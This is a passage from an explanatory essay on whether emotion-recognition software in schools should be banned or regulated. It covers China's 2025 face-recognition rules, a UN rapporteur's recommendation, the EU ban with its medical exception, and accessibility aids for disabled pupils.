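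In June 2025 China added national rules on face recognition. Organisations must assess the effects in advance and may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do. They must normally keep facial data on the device that collected it. The rules define face recognition as identifying an individual, so they probably don't cover a tablet app that only estimates feelings, although their safeguards would suit one well.

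An international proposal has the same gap. In 2024 the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert who reports to the UN, made a non-binding recommendation that countries ban face recognition in schools. Taken literally, the ban would cover cameras that identify pupils at the school gate or the lunch till, but not a tablet that infers their emotions. A country that also wanted to stop emotion inference would have to name it in its law.

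### Ban or regulated use?

The EU justified its ban partly by the weak scientific basis of emotion inference, so some commentators worry that better software would remove the reason for the ban. Kupiec replies that the main reason is the school's power over pupils, which accuracy doesn't reduce. A perfect detector would arguably make the problem worse, because it would reveal feelings a pupil wanted to keep private and she couldn't dispute the reading as false.

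A ban is also easier to apply than a list of conditions. An inspector only has to establish that the software infers emotions from pupils' faces, not whether it is accurate enough for each age group or whether 30 families consented freely. A ban is easier for schools too, because few of them have anybody who can check a supplier's AUC. Permitting only tutoring is difficult because the same equipment can also be used for monitoring.

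The case for regulated use is strongest for a tutoring program that runs on the tablet, offers a hint and stores no data. The Act treats this much like a dashboard that names bored pupils, although the possible harm is far smaller. Its rule also depends more on the source of the data than on the pupil's interests. A school may be able to infer a pupil's frustration from her clicks and keep the record for years, but it can't infer her frustration from her face, even if it deletes the result a second later. One could answer that a camera is more intrusive than a log of clicks, and that schools can use the log instead. On present evidence, they would lose little accuracy in detecting boredom, confusion and frustration.

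Critics can also object that a ban prevents the research that might justify lifting it. The exemption for scientific research only partly answers this, because testing whether a live system helps pupils requires using it in lessons. But there was little evidence of benefit even when such trials were legal, and researchers can still run them in other countries.

The objection about disabled pupils is more serious. The European Commission says that schools may use emotion recognition under the medical exception to assist students with autism or improve accessibility for blind or deaf students. So the ban doesn't block the best-known examples, such as a tablet that describes classmates' expressions to an autistic boy who has trouble understanding them, or one that tells a blind girl whether the person she is talking to is smiling. But the Commission's guidelines also say that therapeutic uses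 require certified medical devices, and they don't explain whether an ordinary accessibility app needs the same certification. If it does, a small developer may give up on making one.

An aid like the autistic boy's tablet would also point its camera at classmates and infer their feelings, though they have no medical reason to take part. The school would have to inform them. A reasonable compromise would be an aid that he switches on during a conversation, and that describes the expression instead of naming the feeling and stores nothing. An app that reports only "she is smiling" wouldn't need the exception, because it doesn't infer an emotion.

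Staff may want software that alerts them when a pupil who can't speak is distressed, and she could benefit from it more than anyone else in the class. Software that detects pain is outside the ban, because pain is a physical state, but software that detects frustration needs the exception. A general-purpose detector may also misread her face more often than any other pupil's. A useful system would probably have to learn her expressions from people who know her well, which would make it closer to a medical aid than to a product for the whole school. This supports a clearer and cheaper route to approval for individual aids, but it doesn't justify letting a school measure the faces of her 29 classmates.
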